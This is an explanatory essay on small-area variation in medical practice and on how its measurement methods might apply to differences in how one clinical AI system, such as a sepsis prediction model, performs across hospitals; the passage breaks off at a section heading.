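# Variation in medical practice between areas as a guide to variation in clinical AI between hospitals

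## Practice variation, clinical AI and the comparison between them

Small-area variation is the difference in how often the populations of neighbouring local areas receive a given treatment or service. Researchers have studied it since the early 1970s, when surgery rates in Vermont turned out to differ widely between communities, and they have found it almost everywhere they have looked. One systematic review, cited in *From data to practice change*, counted 836 published studies from OECD countries. Some of this variation is appropriate, because some populations are sicker than others and patients want different things. But *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation*, a survey of the field, points out that these differences explain only part of it. The rest is unwarranted variation, which is variation in care that illness, patient preference and medical evidence do not explain.

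Hospitals now see similar variation in their software. The same clinical AI system can perform well in one hospital and poorly in another. One example is a model that reads electronic records and warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). If variation in clinical AI is enough like variation in medical practice, fifty years of research on clinicians might help hospitals find where these systems perform poorly and fix them. But nearly all of that research is about people, so applying it to software needs justification.

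### Wennberg's three categories

*Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery* (Wennberg, 2002) sets out a common way to sort unwarranted variation. John Wennberg, a physician who helped found the field, drew on the Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care, which compared the care of Medicare patients (mostly older Americans with public insurance) across 306 hospital referral regions.

Wennberg's first category is effective care, meaning services that good studies have shown to work and that involve no serious trade-off for the patient. Almost everyone eligible should get them, so any shortfall is underuse. His example is the prescription of β blockers, drugs that slow the heart, to patients leaving hospital after a heart attack. In the regions he looked at, which each contained one of the 50 top-ranked US hospitals for heart disease, the share of ideal candidates who received the drug ranged from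 under 40% to 83%.

Preference-sensitive care covers conditions with two or more acceptable treatments, such as early breast cancer, where a surgeon can remove the tumour (lumpectomy) or the whole breast (mastectomy). The patient ought to make the choice, but Wennberg wrote that in practice it tends to depend on medical opinion, which differs from town to town. Boston and New Haven had demographically similar populations and nearly the same overall rate of surgery. Yet New Haven's residents were more than twice as likely to have a coronary bypass, while Bostonians were twice as likely to have surgery on the carotid artery in the neck.

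The third category, supply-sensitive care, covers specialist visits, tests, hospital admissions and intensive care for people with chronic illness. There is little medical evidence on how often these should happen, so their frequency depends on capacity instead. Doctors fill their appointment books, so doubling the number of cardiologists roughly halves the time between repeat visits, without anyone involved being aware of a policy. Among regions served by hospitals with the best reputations for geriatric care, specialist consultations in the last six months of life ranged from fewer than four to 23 per person, and the share of people admitted to intensive care ranged from under 23% to over 45%.

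Wennberg separated the categories because their causes and remedies differ. Reminder systems and registries help with underuse. Decision aids, which explain the options to patients, change the pattern of preference-sensitive treatment. He had fewer remedies for supply-sensitive care and mainly called for studies of how much follow-up chronically ill patients need.

"Unwarranted" remains an awkward term. Wennberg defined it by subtraction, and *Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks* objects that this leaves a residual category which he did not develop further. Anything an analyst fails to measure about the patients ends up in that category. *From data to practice change* concedes that even the most sophisticated measurement cannot fully separate the unwarranted part. A uniform rate is not the goal either, since some variation may reflect good, patient-centred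 care, as *Can feedback approaches reduce unwarranted clinical variation?* notes. *The Role of Electronic Medical Records in Reducing Unwarranted Clinical Variation*, a review of an earlier software remedy for the same problem, quotes a useful rule to keep the variation across patients and limit the variation across clinicians.

### What differs between two copies of one system

An instance is one hospital's running copy of an AI system, with its own version, settings, local training and data connections, so two instances of the same product can have little in common.

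According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the original sepsis model from Epic, the American maker of hospital record software, was a regression formula with fixed coefficients, and the second version, released in November 2022, is a collection of decision trees that learns from each hospital's own data. The version therefore also determines how much local training there is. Local fine-tuning adjusts a supplied model's parameters on one hospital's past records before use, which gives each hospital a slightly different model by design. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2022) considers systems that go on learning after installation. Copies of such a system would change in different ways until the same data produced different outputs at two sites. Hatherley and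 Sparrow call this synchronic variation, to distinguish it from change in a single copy over time. Their paper is conceptual, and when they wrote it regulators had approved only medical AI with fixed parameters.

The right alert threshold, the score at or above which the system alerts staff, can also depend on a hospital's equipment. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British regional programme that applied a vendor's threshold to its breast X-rays and got a recall rate of 48.3%, so nearly half the women would have had to come back for more tests. Local calibration brought the rate down to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the X-ray machines then roughly tripled it, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports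 a milder problem with Google's mammography system at 12 National Health Service sites, where the incoming images differed enough from the earlier ones to require a new threshold. Most earlier evaluations could not have revealed these problems because, according to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, they used one site and one vendor's device.

Field mapping is probably easier to overlook. Someone at each hospital has to connect the local record's fields to the model's inputs, which for Epic's second version include laboratory values, nursing assessments and drug administration. If one hospital records blood pressure in a field that isn't mapped to the model, the same patient gets a different score there. Hatherley and Sparrow argue more generally that local processing code in effect adds another layer to the AI system at each site.

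The measured results of clinical AI depend partly on how staff respond to its output. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians given the same information about a simulated patient prescribed widely different doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. After seeing an AI recommendation, they changed the prescription in 105 of 228 trials, or 46%. Management can also affect how staff respond. Penda, a chain of Kenyan primary-care clinics, used a tool that marks serious problems in a consultation red. After Penda made the tool more reliable and began actively promoting it, the share of visits that ended with a problem still marked red fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the comparison group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that error rates still varied notably between clinics.

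### Measuring an instance

Suppose a sepsis model scores 1,000 patients, of whom 100 develop sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| No alert | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 720 of 900, also 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 80 of 260, or 31%. If the hospital keeps the same model but raises the threshold, the model might flag 60 of the patients with sepsis and 90 of those without it. Sensitivity would then fall to 60%, specificity would rise to 90%, PPV would rise to 40%, and staff would answer 150 alerts instead of 260.

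Two further measures use the scores themselves. Discrimination, which researchers usually report as the AUROC, is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about one in five patients given a 20% risk of sepsis would develop it. A fault that halved every predicted risk would not change the AUROC, but it would badly distort the calibration and, at a fixed threshold, eliminate many alerts. A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee that the alerts will be useful on the ward. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version of Epic's model at four US health systems, but with low PPV and a heavy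 alert burden.

All of these figures depend on the outcome label, the rule that decides from the record whether a patient counts as having had the condition. Changing the definition of sepsis moves patients between the table's columns even when the software stays the same. The figures can also depend on case mix, which covers the age, illnesses and severity of a hospital's patients and how common the target condition is among them. Analysts often try to allow for case mix with a standardised ratio, which divides the number of events observed by the number expected if reference rates applied to the hospital's own patients. If 200 alerts were expected for the patients in the table, the 260 observed would give a ratio of 1.3.

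### How far the parallel holds

In the proposed comparison, the hospital corresponds to the area and its AI instance to the local practice style. This comparison is an inference, and it fits some of Wennberg's categories better than others.

A missed diagnosis resembles underused effective care. If prompt treatment helps patients with sepsis, nearly all of them should set off an alert, and a sensitivity of 60% at one hospital against 80% at another is much like the β blocker figures. But a hospital can give β blockers to every ideal candidate and nobody else, whereas it can always raise an alert's sensitivity by accepting more false alarms. Lower sensitivity is therefore a clear shortfall only when the hospital's specificity is no higher than the other's. An alert is also not a treatment, and the philosopher London (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence in medicine* that prediction is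 useful to patients when it links them to care that researchers have independently shown to be beneficial. Where no such care follows, a missed alert hardly counts as underuse.

The threshold looks more like a preference. Evidence can show how many extra false alarms come with each extra detected case, but it cannot settle how many are worth accepting, and a hospital that accepts 260 alerts to catch 80 cases is not plainly wiser than one that accepts 150 to catch 60. Wennberg wanted the patient to choose, but a vendor or hospital committee sets one threshold for everybody, which is closer to the situation he complained about than to his remedy. In the mammography case, the same threshold produced very different recall rates under different machine software. Two sites with different thresholds may therefore have made the same choice, and a fair comparison has to use the sensitivity and specificity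 that each threshold yields.

The match is most speculative for supply-sensitive care, where it is still conjecture. A hospital with plenty of nurses can set a low alert threshold, while a stretched one will raise it or silence alerts, so alert volume may follow staffing as admissions follow beds. Staffing could also affect alerts less visibly, because where staff take more blood tests and record more observations, the model receives more data and its score has more chances to cross the threshold. If that happens, local capacity would shape alerts without anyone having decided that it should, as Wennberg described among doctors.

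### Where software and clinicians part ways

A hospital can copy an instance, reset it to last month's version and run it again on the same patients, which is impossible with clinicians. Wennberg had to infer practice style from different patients in different towns, and any unmeasured difference between them could also have explained the variation. Running one set of records through two instances rules out that explanation, at least for the software's output. The intensive-care simulation partly achieves this with physicians, but they cannot be reset after seeing a case.

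Correcting a model also differs from correcting clinicians. The standard remedy for clinicians is audit and feedback, which measures their practice over a period and gives them the results, usually against a target or their peers. It relies on people reading their figures and changing what they do, and the average gain in randomised trials has been modest. A model does not respond to a report about itself, so the report has to reach someone who can alter the threshold, repair a data connection or call the vendor. Once that person acts, the change applies to every later patient. Damage can be just as sudden, as happened in the British programme after its equipment upgrade.

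Hatherley and Sparrow explain why copying the best instance everywhere may not be the right remedy for variation. Hospitals could keep their copies identical through federated learning, which trains a shared model across many sites without moving the patient records. But a single model may perform poorly at many of those sites, and it may favor the largest group of patients over smaller ones. If the copies are allowed to diverge, however, some hospitals could end up with a version so far behind the others that it is effectively obsolete. Some variation between instances is therefore warranted, as is some variation between areas, and distinguishing warranted from unwarranted variation is no easier for instances than for areas.

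The denominators also differ. The Dartmouth Atlas counted the residents of each region, while a hospital's figures cover only its own patients. Referral patterns can make those patients unlike the local population, so case mix can distort comparisons between hospitals more than comparisons between regions.

### Who has joined the two subjects

London warned in 2022 that AI could widen unwarranted variation in medical practice in two ways. First, hospitals may use a prediction to steer care without evidence that doing so helps. Many did this when they allocated services by predicted cost, and so gave Black patients lower priority than equally sick White patients. Second, developers keep producing overlapping models for the same task, and their merits are hard to compare. London cites a count in which 93 of 130 AI devices approved in the United States appeared not to have been evaluated at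 multiple sites. He writes mainly about different products, so his argument applies only indirectly to copies of one product. He also argues from examples and does not measure any increase in variation.

By contrast, *Real-world implementation of AI-assisted starting gonadotropin dosing in routine ovarian stimulation*, a study of fertility treatment, found that starting doses of the hormone that stimulates the ovaries varied much less where doctors used an AI tool. But use of the tool coincided completely with the doctors' level of experience, so experience may explain the difference. Less variation also does not necessarily mean better care, and the study detected no difference in live births, though with considerable uncertainty.

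A review by Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) starts with the differences between clinicians, which decades of standardisation have not removed. AI seemed to offer a solution because an algorithm would give the same answer every time and randomised trials showed that AI assistance improved clinicians' performance on average. But the gap between clinicians can widen even as average performance improves, if those who were already good benefit most. The expectation of the same answer every time also assumes that there is only one instance of the algorithm.

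Work on organ transplantation shows practice variation entering an AI system through the documents it retrieves. *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education* (2026) compares the guidance an AI assistant would retrieve from 102 handbooks that US transplant centres give to patients. The related *When Documents Disagree* (2026) reports a divergence rate, which measures how often a centre's guidance conflicted with that of others. The rate ranged from 0.139 to 0.255 across 23 centres, and the pattern persisted after the analysis controlled for the amount of data. By topic, the rate was highest for monitoring and follow-up (0.277) and lower for medications (0.120). An assistant that answers from the local handbook would pass these disagreements on to patients even if every centre ran identical software.

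None of this work tests whether methods developed for clinicians also work for clinical AI, and no published study appears to have done so. A direct test would apply one of these methods, such as a case-mix-adjusted ranking or a feedback report comparing each clinician with peers, to many instances of one AI system. It would then check whether the method identified the faulty instances or led hospitals to repair them.

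## Observational studies of areas and of patients who move between them

Most of the evidence on practice variation comes from observational studies, in which researchers compare areas without intervening. This makes the studies large and fairly cheap, but researchers have to rule out chance and differences between patients before they can attribute the variation to doctors. They can use statistics to rule out chance. Ruling out differences between patients is harder, and the most convincing attempts use data on patients who move between areas.

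### How a small-area study works

A small-area study first has to define its areas. County boundaries are a poor choice because people cross them to reach a hospital. In *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, Wennberg and Cooper (1996) grouped postal codes into 3,436 hospital service areas according to where Medicare patients went into hospital. They then combined these into the 306 referral regions according to where residents went for major heart surgery and neurosurgery.

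Researchers assign each event to the area where the patient lives, even if treatment took place elsewhere. A villager who has a knee replaced in the city counts towards the village's rate. The denominator is everyone who lives in the area, including people who never saw a doctor. A hospital that attracts many outsiders therefore does not inflate its own area's rate.

The next step is to standardise for age and sex, as *Is there much variation in variation?* (Ibáñez, Librero and colleagues, 2009) did for 147 Spanish health areas. The study split each area's population into eight age groups for each sex, multiplied the number of people in each group by that group's operation rate across all the areas, and added up the results. The total is the number of operations expected if the area's residents had them at the overall rates. Dividing the observed number by the expected number gives the standardised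 ratio.

Suppose the overall rate of an operation is 1 per 1,000 people under 65 and 10 per 1,000 people aged 65 or over. At those rates, a retirement town with 6,000 younger and 4,000 older residents would have 6 + 40 = 46 operations, and a university town with 9,000 younger and 1,000 older residents would have 9 + 10 = 19. If the actual numbers are 46 and 30, the retirement town has the higher crude rate, 4.6 per 1,000 against 3.0, but the university town has the higher standardised ratio (actual operations divided by expected operations), about 1.6 against 1.0.

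Standardisation adjusts only for differences that have been measured. The figure of 1.6 could therefore reflect surgeons who are more willing to operate, or more knee problems in the university town for some reason other than age and sex, such as a large rugby club.

### From English schools to the Dartmouth Atlas

The classic early example is the British paediatrician J. Allison Glover's 1938 paper on tonsillectomy. The operation had been routine for decades. *‘A Wicked Operation’?* (Dwyer-Hemmings, 2018) reports that surgeons performed it on at least 80,000 British schoolchildren a year at the start of the twentieth century. As Wennberg and Cooper recount, Glover found that more than 50% of children had the operation in some school districts and less than 10% in others. The rate also varied with the school doctors who examined the children.

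Wennberg encountered the same puzzle in Vermont in the early 1970s, when he ran a state programme that analysed how different communities used medical resources. According to Dartmouth Medicine, a medical school magazine, he examined hospital discharge records and found that doctors in neighbouring communities practised very differently. Tonsillectomy was one of the operations that varied. In *Vermont Surgery Study*, Wennberg put the national total at over a million tonsillectomies a year, at an estimated cost of more than $250 million, and called the operation the main reason children went into hospital.

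John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn published the Vermont results as *Small area variations in health care delivery* (1973). They reported wide differences between neighbouring communities in resources, spending and use of services, and concluded that it was considerably uncertain how much good different levels of care did. Comparing neighbouring communities gave stronger evidence than comparing distant cities would have, because neighbouring populations are less likely to differ greatly in health. Vermont's tonsillectomy rate later fell after doctors saw their own figures, but the 1973 paper only described the differences. Related studies in Vermont and Maine linked the differences to supply, with more admissions where there were more beds and more surgery where there were more surgeons.

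Boston and New Haven were well suited to comparison because their populations were similar and both had prestigious medical centres. Wennberg and Cooper report that in 1989 Boston's residents used more than 4.3 hospital beds per 1,000 people and New Haven's fewer than 2.3. Hospital spending per person was $1,524 in Boston and $777 in New Haven. Most of Boston's extra beds held patients with common conditions such as pneumonia and heart failure, whom New Haven's doctors more often treated outside hospital. At New Haven's rates, Boston and neighbouring Brookline would have needed 1,529 fewer beds.

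Surgery followed a different pattern. New Haven's residents had more hysterectomies and bypass operations, while Bostonians had more hip and knee replacements. Bostonians with diseased coronary arteries were more likely to get drugs or angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery with a small balloon. No single trait, such as a city's general enthusiasm for treatment, explains all these differences.

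The Dartmouth Atlas extended the comparison to the whole United States. In 1993 Honolulu had 2.2 hospital beds per 1,000 residents and New Orleans had 5.2, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Medicare paid about $2,800 per enrollee in the Minneapolis region and $6,400 in the Miami region. Its spending on home health care varied far more, from $46 per enrollee in Rochester, Minnesota, to $1,177 in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Wennberg and Cooper wrote that differences in underlying illness could not explain the variation in hospital use, and that people in low-spending regions were no sicker than people in high-spending ones. Later studies of patients who moved between regions give reason to doubt that differences between patients matter so little.

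### Separating real variation from chance

Surgery rates in small areas can vary widely by chance. Suppose 2,000 children live in an area where the true tonsillectomy rate is 1% a year, so surgeons operate on 20 of them in an average year. The standard deviation of a count like this is roughly its square root, here about 4.5, and in about 19 years out of 20 the count will fall within two standard deviations of the average, or between about 11 and 29 operations. One such area could therefore have more than two and a half times as many operations as another by chance alone. In an area with 200,000 children and the same rate, the range would be about 1,913 to 2,087, or 4% either way.

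Comparing many areas makes the problem worse. If 100 areas each had 2,000 children and the same true rate, about three would fall outside the range of 11 to 29 in any one year, and those three would attract attention. *An integrated framework for the geographic surveillance of chronic disease* warns that a map of disease risk can show plenty of apparent variation even when the underlying risk is constant, and that readers who compare its regions are in effect running many informal tests.

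A formal test starts by assuming that every area has the same underlying risk, so that counts differ from expectation only by chance. Ibáñez and colleagues simulated counts for all 147 Spanish areas thousands of times under that assumption and calculated a measure of variation for each simulation. If the value from the real data exceeds 95% of the simulated values, chance is a poor explanation.

A chi-squared test can show that variation between areas exceeds chance, but not that the variation is large. The statistic adds up (O − E)²/E over all areas, where O is observed cases and E is expected ones. In Spain it was 2,395 for hip fracture admissions and 1,307 for pacemaker implants, yet the relative differences between areas were larger for pacemakers. The statistic was higher for hip fractures because there were nearly three times as many of them, which makes even modest differences easy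 to detect.

The most common measure of how much rates vary between areas is the highest area's rate divided by the lowest area's. It is easy to understand, but it depends only on the two most extreme areas, which are often the smallest. In the Spanish data, this ratio was 20.6 for appendectomy, but it dropped to 2.5 when Ibáñez and colleagues compared the 95th percentile with the 5th instead. They couldn't calculate the highest-to-lowest ratio for pacemakers and hernia repairs because some areas had no cases, which made the lowest rate zero.

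McPherson and colleagues proposed a better measure in 1982, the systematic component of variation (SCV). *Practice variation in surgical treatment for lumbar degenerative disc disease*, a Dutch study of back surgery, gives the formula for N areas:

SCV = (100 / N) × [ Σ (O − E)² / E² − Σ 1/E ]

The first sum measures how far each area's standardised ratio lies from 1. An area with 30 operations against 20 expected is 50% too high, so it contributes 0.5², or 0.25. The second sum subtracts the average contribution of chance, which for this area is 1/20, or 0.05, leaving 0.20. An area with 3,000 operations against 2,000 expected also contributes 0.25, but the formula subtracts only 0.0005, because chance causes proportionally less variation in larger counts. If the areas differ only by chance, the SCV should be near zero.

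The SCV without its factor of 100 estimates the variance of the areas' underlying relative rates. The Spanish figure for knee replacement was 0.25, whose square root is 0.5, so a typical area's true rate differed from the average by roughly half. For hip fracture the SCV was 0.07, which implies a typical difference of about a quarter.

Researchers often sort SCVs into bands. The Dutch study calls anything below 5 low, 5 to 10 high, and 10 or more very high. *Geographic variation in the utilisation of specialist healthcare*, a Norwegian study of severe mental illness, cites a suggestion that values above 3 probably reflect differences in medical practice. These bands are somewhat doubtful, because Ibáñez and colleagues picked pacemakers as an example of a *low*-variation procedure, yet its SCV of 12 on the same scale counts as very high. No value of the SCV can show that practice is responsible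 for the variation. The formula removes variation due to chance, and standardisation removes variation due to age and sex, but any other difference in illness or preference stays in the "systematic" part.

Extreme areas also affect the SCV, though less than they affect the high-low ratio. The SCV for pacemakers fell from 12 to 5 when Ibáñez and colleagues dropped the most extreme areas. They preferred an empirical Bayes estimate, which assumes that the logarithms of the areas' true relative rates follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. In their simulations, this estimate was the best at distinguishing greater variation from lesser, and it did not depend on how common the procedure was. The relaunched *Swiss health care atlas* now reports such an estimate alongside the SCV. It also reports a high-low ratio based on the 80th and 20th percentiles of rates smoothed by a statistical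 model.

### Whether a high rate is a wrong rate

Two well-known American studies found that inappropriate procedures explained little of the difference in rates between areas. Chassin and colleagues (1987) studied areas with high and low use of three procedures, among them coronary angiography (X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries). Reviewers compared patients' records with expert physicians' criteria for when each procedure was appropriate. They found inappropriate procedures in both high-use and low-use areas, in proportions too similar to explain the gap in rates. Leape and colleagues (1990) repeated the exercise across 23 counties of one state and again found that inappropriate use explained little of the variation.

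This result meant that cutting costs by bringing areas with high rates down to the average would remove appropriate operations along with inappropriate ones. Record reviews of this kind cover only patients who had the procedure, so they can't show how much of a low rate comes from patients who needed it and never got it.

Sometimes the problem may be too little care. *Geographic Variation in Mental Health Treatment Utilization* (Ding, 2026) found that higher use of mental health treatment among Medicare patients was associated with a lower risk of emergency visits for self-harm. For total health care, however, higher use is not generally associated with better outcomes. Wennberg and Cooper argued that for many operations the right rate is whatever fully informed patients would choose, and that nobody could determine it from existing rates.

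The same caution should apply to hospitals that compare their AI systems, although this is an inference. If copies of the same sepsis model alert on 26% of patients at one hospital and 15% at another, the difference may well be real, but it does not show which hospital has the fault, or whether either does. To find out, someone would have to check what happened to the patients with alerts and to a sample of those without.

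### Patients who move

By the 2010s, researchers could show that areas differed by more than chance, but they disagreed about how much of the difference came from the patients. Better spending data don't settle this. In a study of 3,110 US counties described in AJMC's *What Drives Health Care Spending Differences Across US Counties?*, how often people sought and received care accounted for nearly 65% of the variation in spending. But people may receive more care because they are sicker or because their doctors order more. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses does little to separate these explanations, because diagnoses also depend on local practice.

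*Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, 2016) uses patients who move to separate the effects of patients and places. For example, people in Miami use much more care than people in Minneapolis. If Miami's doctors and hospitals cause the whole difference, a patient who moves from Miami to Minneapolis should drop to the Minneapolis level of use straight after the move. If the whole difference arises because Miami's residents are sicker or keener on treatment, the patient should go on using as much care as before. A drop of half the gap would suggest that patients and places matter about equally.

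The three economists used Medicare claims from 1998 to 2008 for 2.5 million people over 65, of whom about 500,000 had moved once between referral regions. They measured each person's use of care each year as spending adjusted for local prices, and took its logarithm. Their equation, which appears in full in Finkelstein and colleagues, is:

yᵢⱼₜ = αᵢ + γⱼ + τₜ + xᵢₜβ + εᵢⱼₜ

Here y is the log of health care use by patient i, living in region j, in year t. The patient effect α covers characteristics that move with the patient, such as lasting illness or a liking for doctors. The place effect γ covers characteristics of the region, including doctors' habits, hospital capacity and financial incentives. The term τ allows for national change from year to year, xβ for the patient's age and the number of years before or after a move, and ε for everything else.

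If nobody moved, the equation would have no unique solution. A region with heavy use might have a high area effect γ or residents with high patient effects α, and the data would look the same either way. Patients who move make it possible to separate the two, because their α stays fixed while γ changes.

Moving may itself change how much care people use, perhaps because illness prompted the move or because a new doctor orders tests. So the economists compared moves in opposite directions. Suppose use rises by 0.5 log units among people who move from a low-use region to a high-use one, and falls by 0.3 among people who move the other way. If moving itself adds 0.1 both ways, the difference between the places is 0.4, which is half the gap between +0.5 and −0.3.

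Finkelstein and colleagues found that patients' use of care jumped sharply in the year they moved, by about half the difference between the old region and the new one. It then stayed almost flat for up to nine years. In the full model, patients accounted for 47% of the difference between above-median and below-median regions, and places for 53%. The patient share was 41% between the top and bottom quarters of regions, and 39% between the top and bottom tenths. It was only 30% between Miami and Minneapolis, but that figure is less certain because it is based on few movers.

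The main estimate, that 40–50% of the variation comes from patients, depends partly on how use is measured. When the economists used the model to predict differences in use itself rather than in its logarithm, giving every region the same patients shrank the differences by only 27%, while giving every region the same place effect shrank them by 72%. Logarithms give more weight to differences among people who use little care. The estimate depends even more on the type of care. Patients accounted for 71% of the variation in whether people visited an emergency room but only 9% of the variation in diagnostic tests. This makes sense because people decide for themselves to go to an emergency room, while doctors order the tests.

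### Assumptions and objections

The design fails if people's health changes just as they move and the change is related to where they go. Suppose people who suddenly fall ill tend to move to regions with intensive medicine. Their use of care would rise because of the illness, but the model would count the rise as an effect of the place. Finkelstein and colleagues couldn't exclude this, but they looked for signs of it. A gradual decline in health should raise use before the move, and they found only a small rise. A sudden illness should cause a temporary increase in treatment, and they saw no such pattern. In a separate survey of older Americans, 31% of movers said they wanted to be with or near their children, while 13% mentioned health problems or services.

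Applying the 47% to everyone also requires that movers respond to a place as other people do. Movers and non-movers looked broadly similar in the Medicare data, but in the survey movers were more likely to be white, unmarried and better educated, according to the appendix to Finkelstein and colleagues. If doctors treat patients with these characteristics differently, the figure applies only to movers.

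Using the logarithm also assumes that places multiply the use of care instead of adding to it. A region that spends twice as much per chronic condition fits this assumption, because its extra spending on a patient with two conditions is twice that on a patient with one. The assumption fails if a region gives everybody the same flu jab, since that adds the same amount to each patient's care. The economists relaxed this assumption by letting place effects differ between age groups, and the results hardly changed.

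Habit is a subtler problem, because someone who spent thirty years in Miami may have learned to expect frequent tests and may keep asking for them in Minneapolis. The model would then count Miami's past influence as a trait of the patient. If such habits were fading, patients' use of care should have drifted towards the local average in the years after a move, and it didn't. But the patients were all over 65, and the study could not detect habits that had formed decades earlier and never faded.

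Even if every assumption holds, the patient share differs from the warranted share. Patients may want treatment because somebody misinformed them, and a hospital may do more of an operation because its surgeons are unusually good at it. About half of the patient share (a quarter of the total variation) was associated with measured differences in health, after correction for local recording habits. The rest could reflect preferences or unmeasured illness. The calculation also holds each place's doctors and hospitals fixed, although places adapt to their patients over time. For example, a region with sicker people tends to acquire more specialists.

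### Later studies of movers

Other researchers have applied the design elsewhere, with very different results. The table gives the share of regional variation that each study attributed to places. Besides the original study, the sources are Elek and Kungl (2023) for Hungary; the conference paper *Causes of regional variation in health-care use* for Germany; *Place-Based Variation in Health Care* (Luan, Leal and colleagues, 2025) for the US military; and Ding's study of mental health.

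| Study | Patients | Care | Share due to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finkelstein and colleagues | US Medicare, over 65 | All use | 53% |
| Elek and Kungl | Hungary | Outpatient spending | 68% |
| Elek and Kungl | Hungary | Drug spending | 35% |
| Elek and Kungl | Hungary | Inpatient spending | Almost none |
| *Causes of regional variation in health-care use* | Germany, members of a group of insurers | All use | 10% |
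| Luan and colleagues | US military and families, aged 5 to 64 | All use | As much as 80% |
| Ding | US Medicare | Mental health services | 45.8% |
| Ding | US Medicare | Mental health drugs | 15.1% |

The military study most directly addresses the objection that movers choose where to go. The armed forces order their personnel to move, which makes it much harder for sick people to choose areas with more intensive care. If such choices had created the place effect in the Medicare study, the effect should have been smaller among military families, but it was larger. The comparison is loose because the military patients were younger and had a different health system, though it still weakens the objection.

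The same study weakens some popular explanations for place effects. Military doctors draw salaries and patients pay almost nothing, so financial incentives can't explain much. Luan and colleagues think differences in physicians' beliefs are the most likely cause. *Geographic variation within the military health system* had already reported high variation for most of the procedures it examined, even though the system is centrally managed and its medical staff rotate between sites. Central management evidently does not guarantee uniform practice, which may matter to a hospital chain that buys one AI product for all its sites.

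In *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024) divided the place effect further by following both patients and physicians who moved. They found that at least a third of the geographic variation came from how intensively physicians treated otherwise similar patients. About three-fifths of this physician contribution came from different styles within the same specialty. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that physicians mattered three times as much as all other features of local supply.

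Callison, Kaestner and Ward (2021), in *Do Supply-Side Forces Explain Geographic Variation in Health Care Use?*, also found evidence that local supply helps cause differences in health care use between areas of the United States. They studied uninsured people as they became eligible for Medicare, so their design did not depend on patients moving.

Migration can create regional differences as well as help researchers measure them. *Health drain* (Salm, Kulshreshtha and Wübker, 2025) used data on the whole Dutch population and estimated that moves within the country between 1998 and 2018 explained 29.3% of regional variation in health costs and raised average costs in economically disadvantaged provinces by up to 3.4%. Patients are not distributed randomly across regions, and their distribution can change during a study.

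The share of variation explained by place ranges from almost nothing to 80%, so the American estimate of "about half" is not a sound guess for clinical AI. Even within inpatient care, place explained most of the variation in the United States and almost none in Hungary. The method may transfer to clinical AI, but each new setting needs its own estimate.

### What carries over to clinical AI

None of these studies involved AI, so what follows is inference.

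Small-area researchers count everyone who could have had the operation, and hospitals could likewise count every patient their AI systems should have scored. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis, but a broken data connection means that the model never scores 20 of them. It flags 64 of the other 80. A report on scored patients alone would give a sensitivity of 80%, but the sensitivity among all patients with sepsis is 64%. The denominator should therefore come from the hospital's admissions rather than the system's log.

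Counting by residence could also reveal errors discovered elsewhere, such as a cancer that one hospital's system overlooks and another hospital finds a year later. The first hospital's records may never show the error, but a regional register would. Patients do go elsewhere for care. Finkelstein and colleagues found that about 16% of claims came from outside the patient's home region, even with regions as large as the Dartmouth Atlas's.

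Hospitals also need to test whether differences could be due to chance before they rank anything. Suppose two hospitals each run a copy of a sepsis model, and both copies have a true sensitivity of 80%. If each hospital has 100 patients with sepsis, the measured sensitivities could easily be 76% and 84%. In a comparison of 20 hospitals, one will probably look bad by chance alone.

The SCV's correction for chance assumes that events are rare, but successful detections are common. With 80 detections expected among 100 patients, the formula subtracts 1/80, or 0.0125, although chance contributes only 0.0025. The SCV could therefore hide real differences between hospitals. Counting the 20 expected misses instead makes the correction much more accurate, since the formula then subtracts 0.05 and chance contributes 0.04. Repeated alerts make the formula subtract too little, because nine alerts from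 one patient are not nine independent events, and the number of alerts varies by chance more than the formula assumes. Small-area researchers have the same difficulty with repeat admissions.

Patients treated at two hospitals could help to separate the effects of the patients from those of the site, much as movers do. If the same people regularly receive higher risk scores at one hospital than at the other, the difference is unlikely to come from lasting traits of the patients. People who attend two hospitals for routine care of a stable illness would suit this comparison better than emergency transfers. Doctors usually transfer patients because their condition has changed, and the Medicare study had to argue that this kind of coincidence did not explain its results. Most transfers also probably run from small hospitals to specialist ones, so there would be few moves in the opposite direction.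 *Long-term returns to local health-care spending* uses another group, "visitors" who went into hospital outside their home area after a heart attack, but its causal conclusions hold only if chance decides who is a visitor.

Running one patient's record through both hospitals' copies of the software requires no assumption about why patients travel, but it captures less of the difference between the hospitals, because the record was produced by the first hospital's testing and record-keeping. A patient seen at the second hospital gets its tests and record-keeping as well as its software, so any difference in scores reflects the whole site.

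## Observation of the same AI system at several hospitals

Studies that compare one clinical AI system across hospitals resemble small-area studies but cover far fewer places. Ibáñez and colleagues compared 147 Spanish health areas, whereas the main study of the current Epic Sepsis Model covers four American health systems. With so few sites, researchers may be unable to tell what causes the differences, even if they can measure them precisely.

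The Epic model has the most evidence behind it and is unusually widespread. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Version 1

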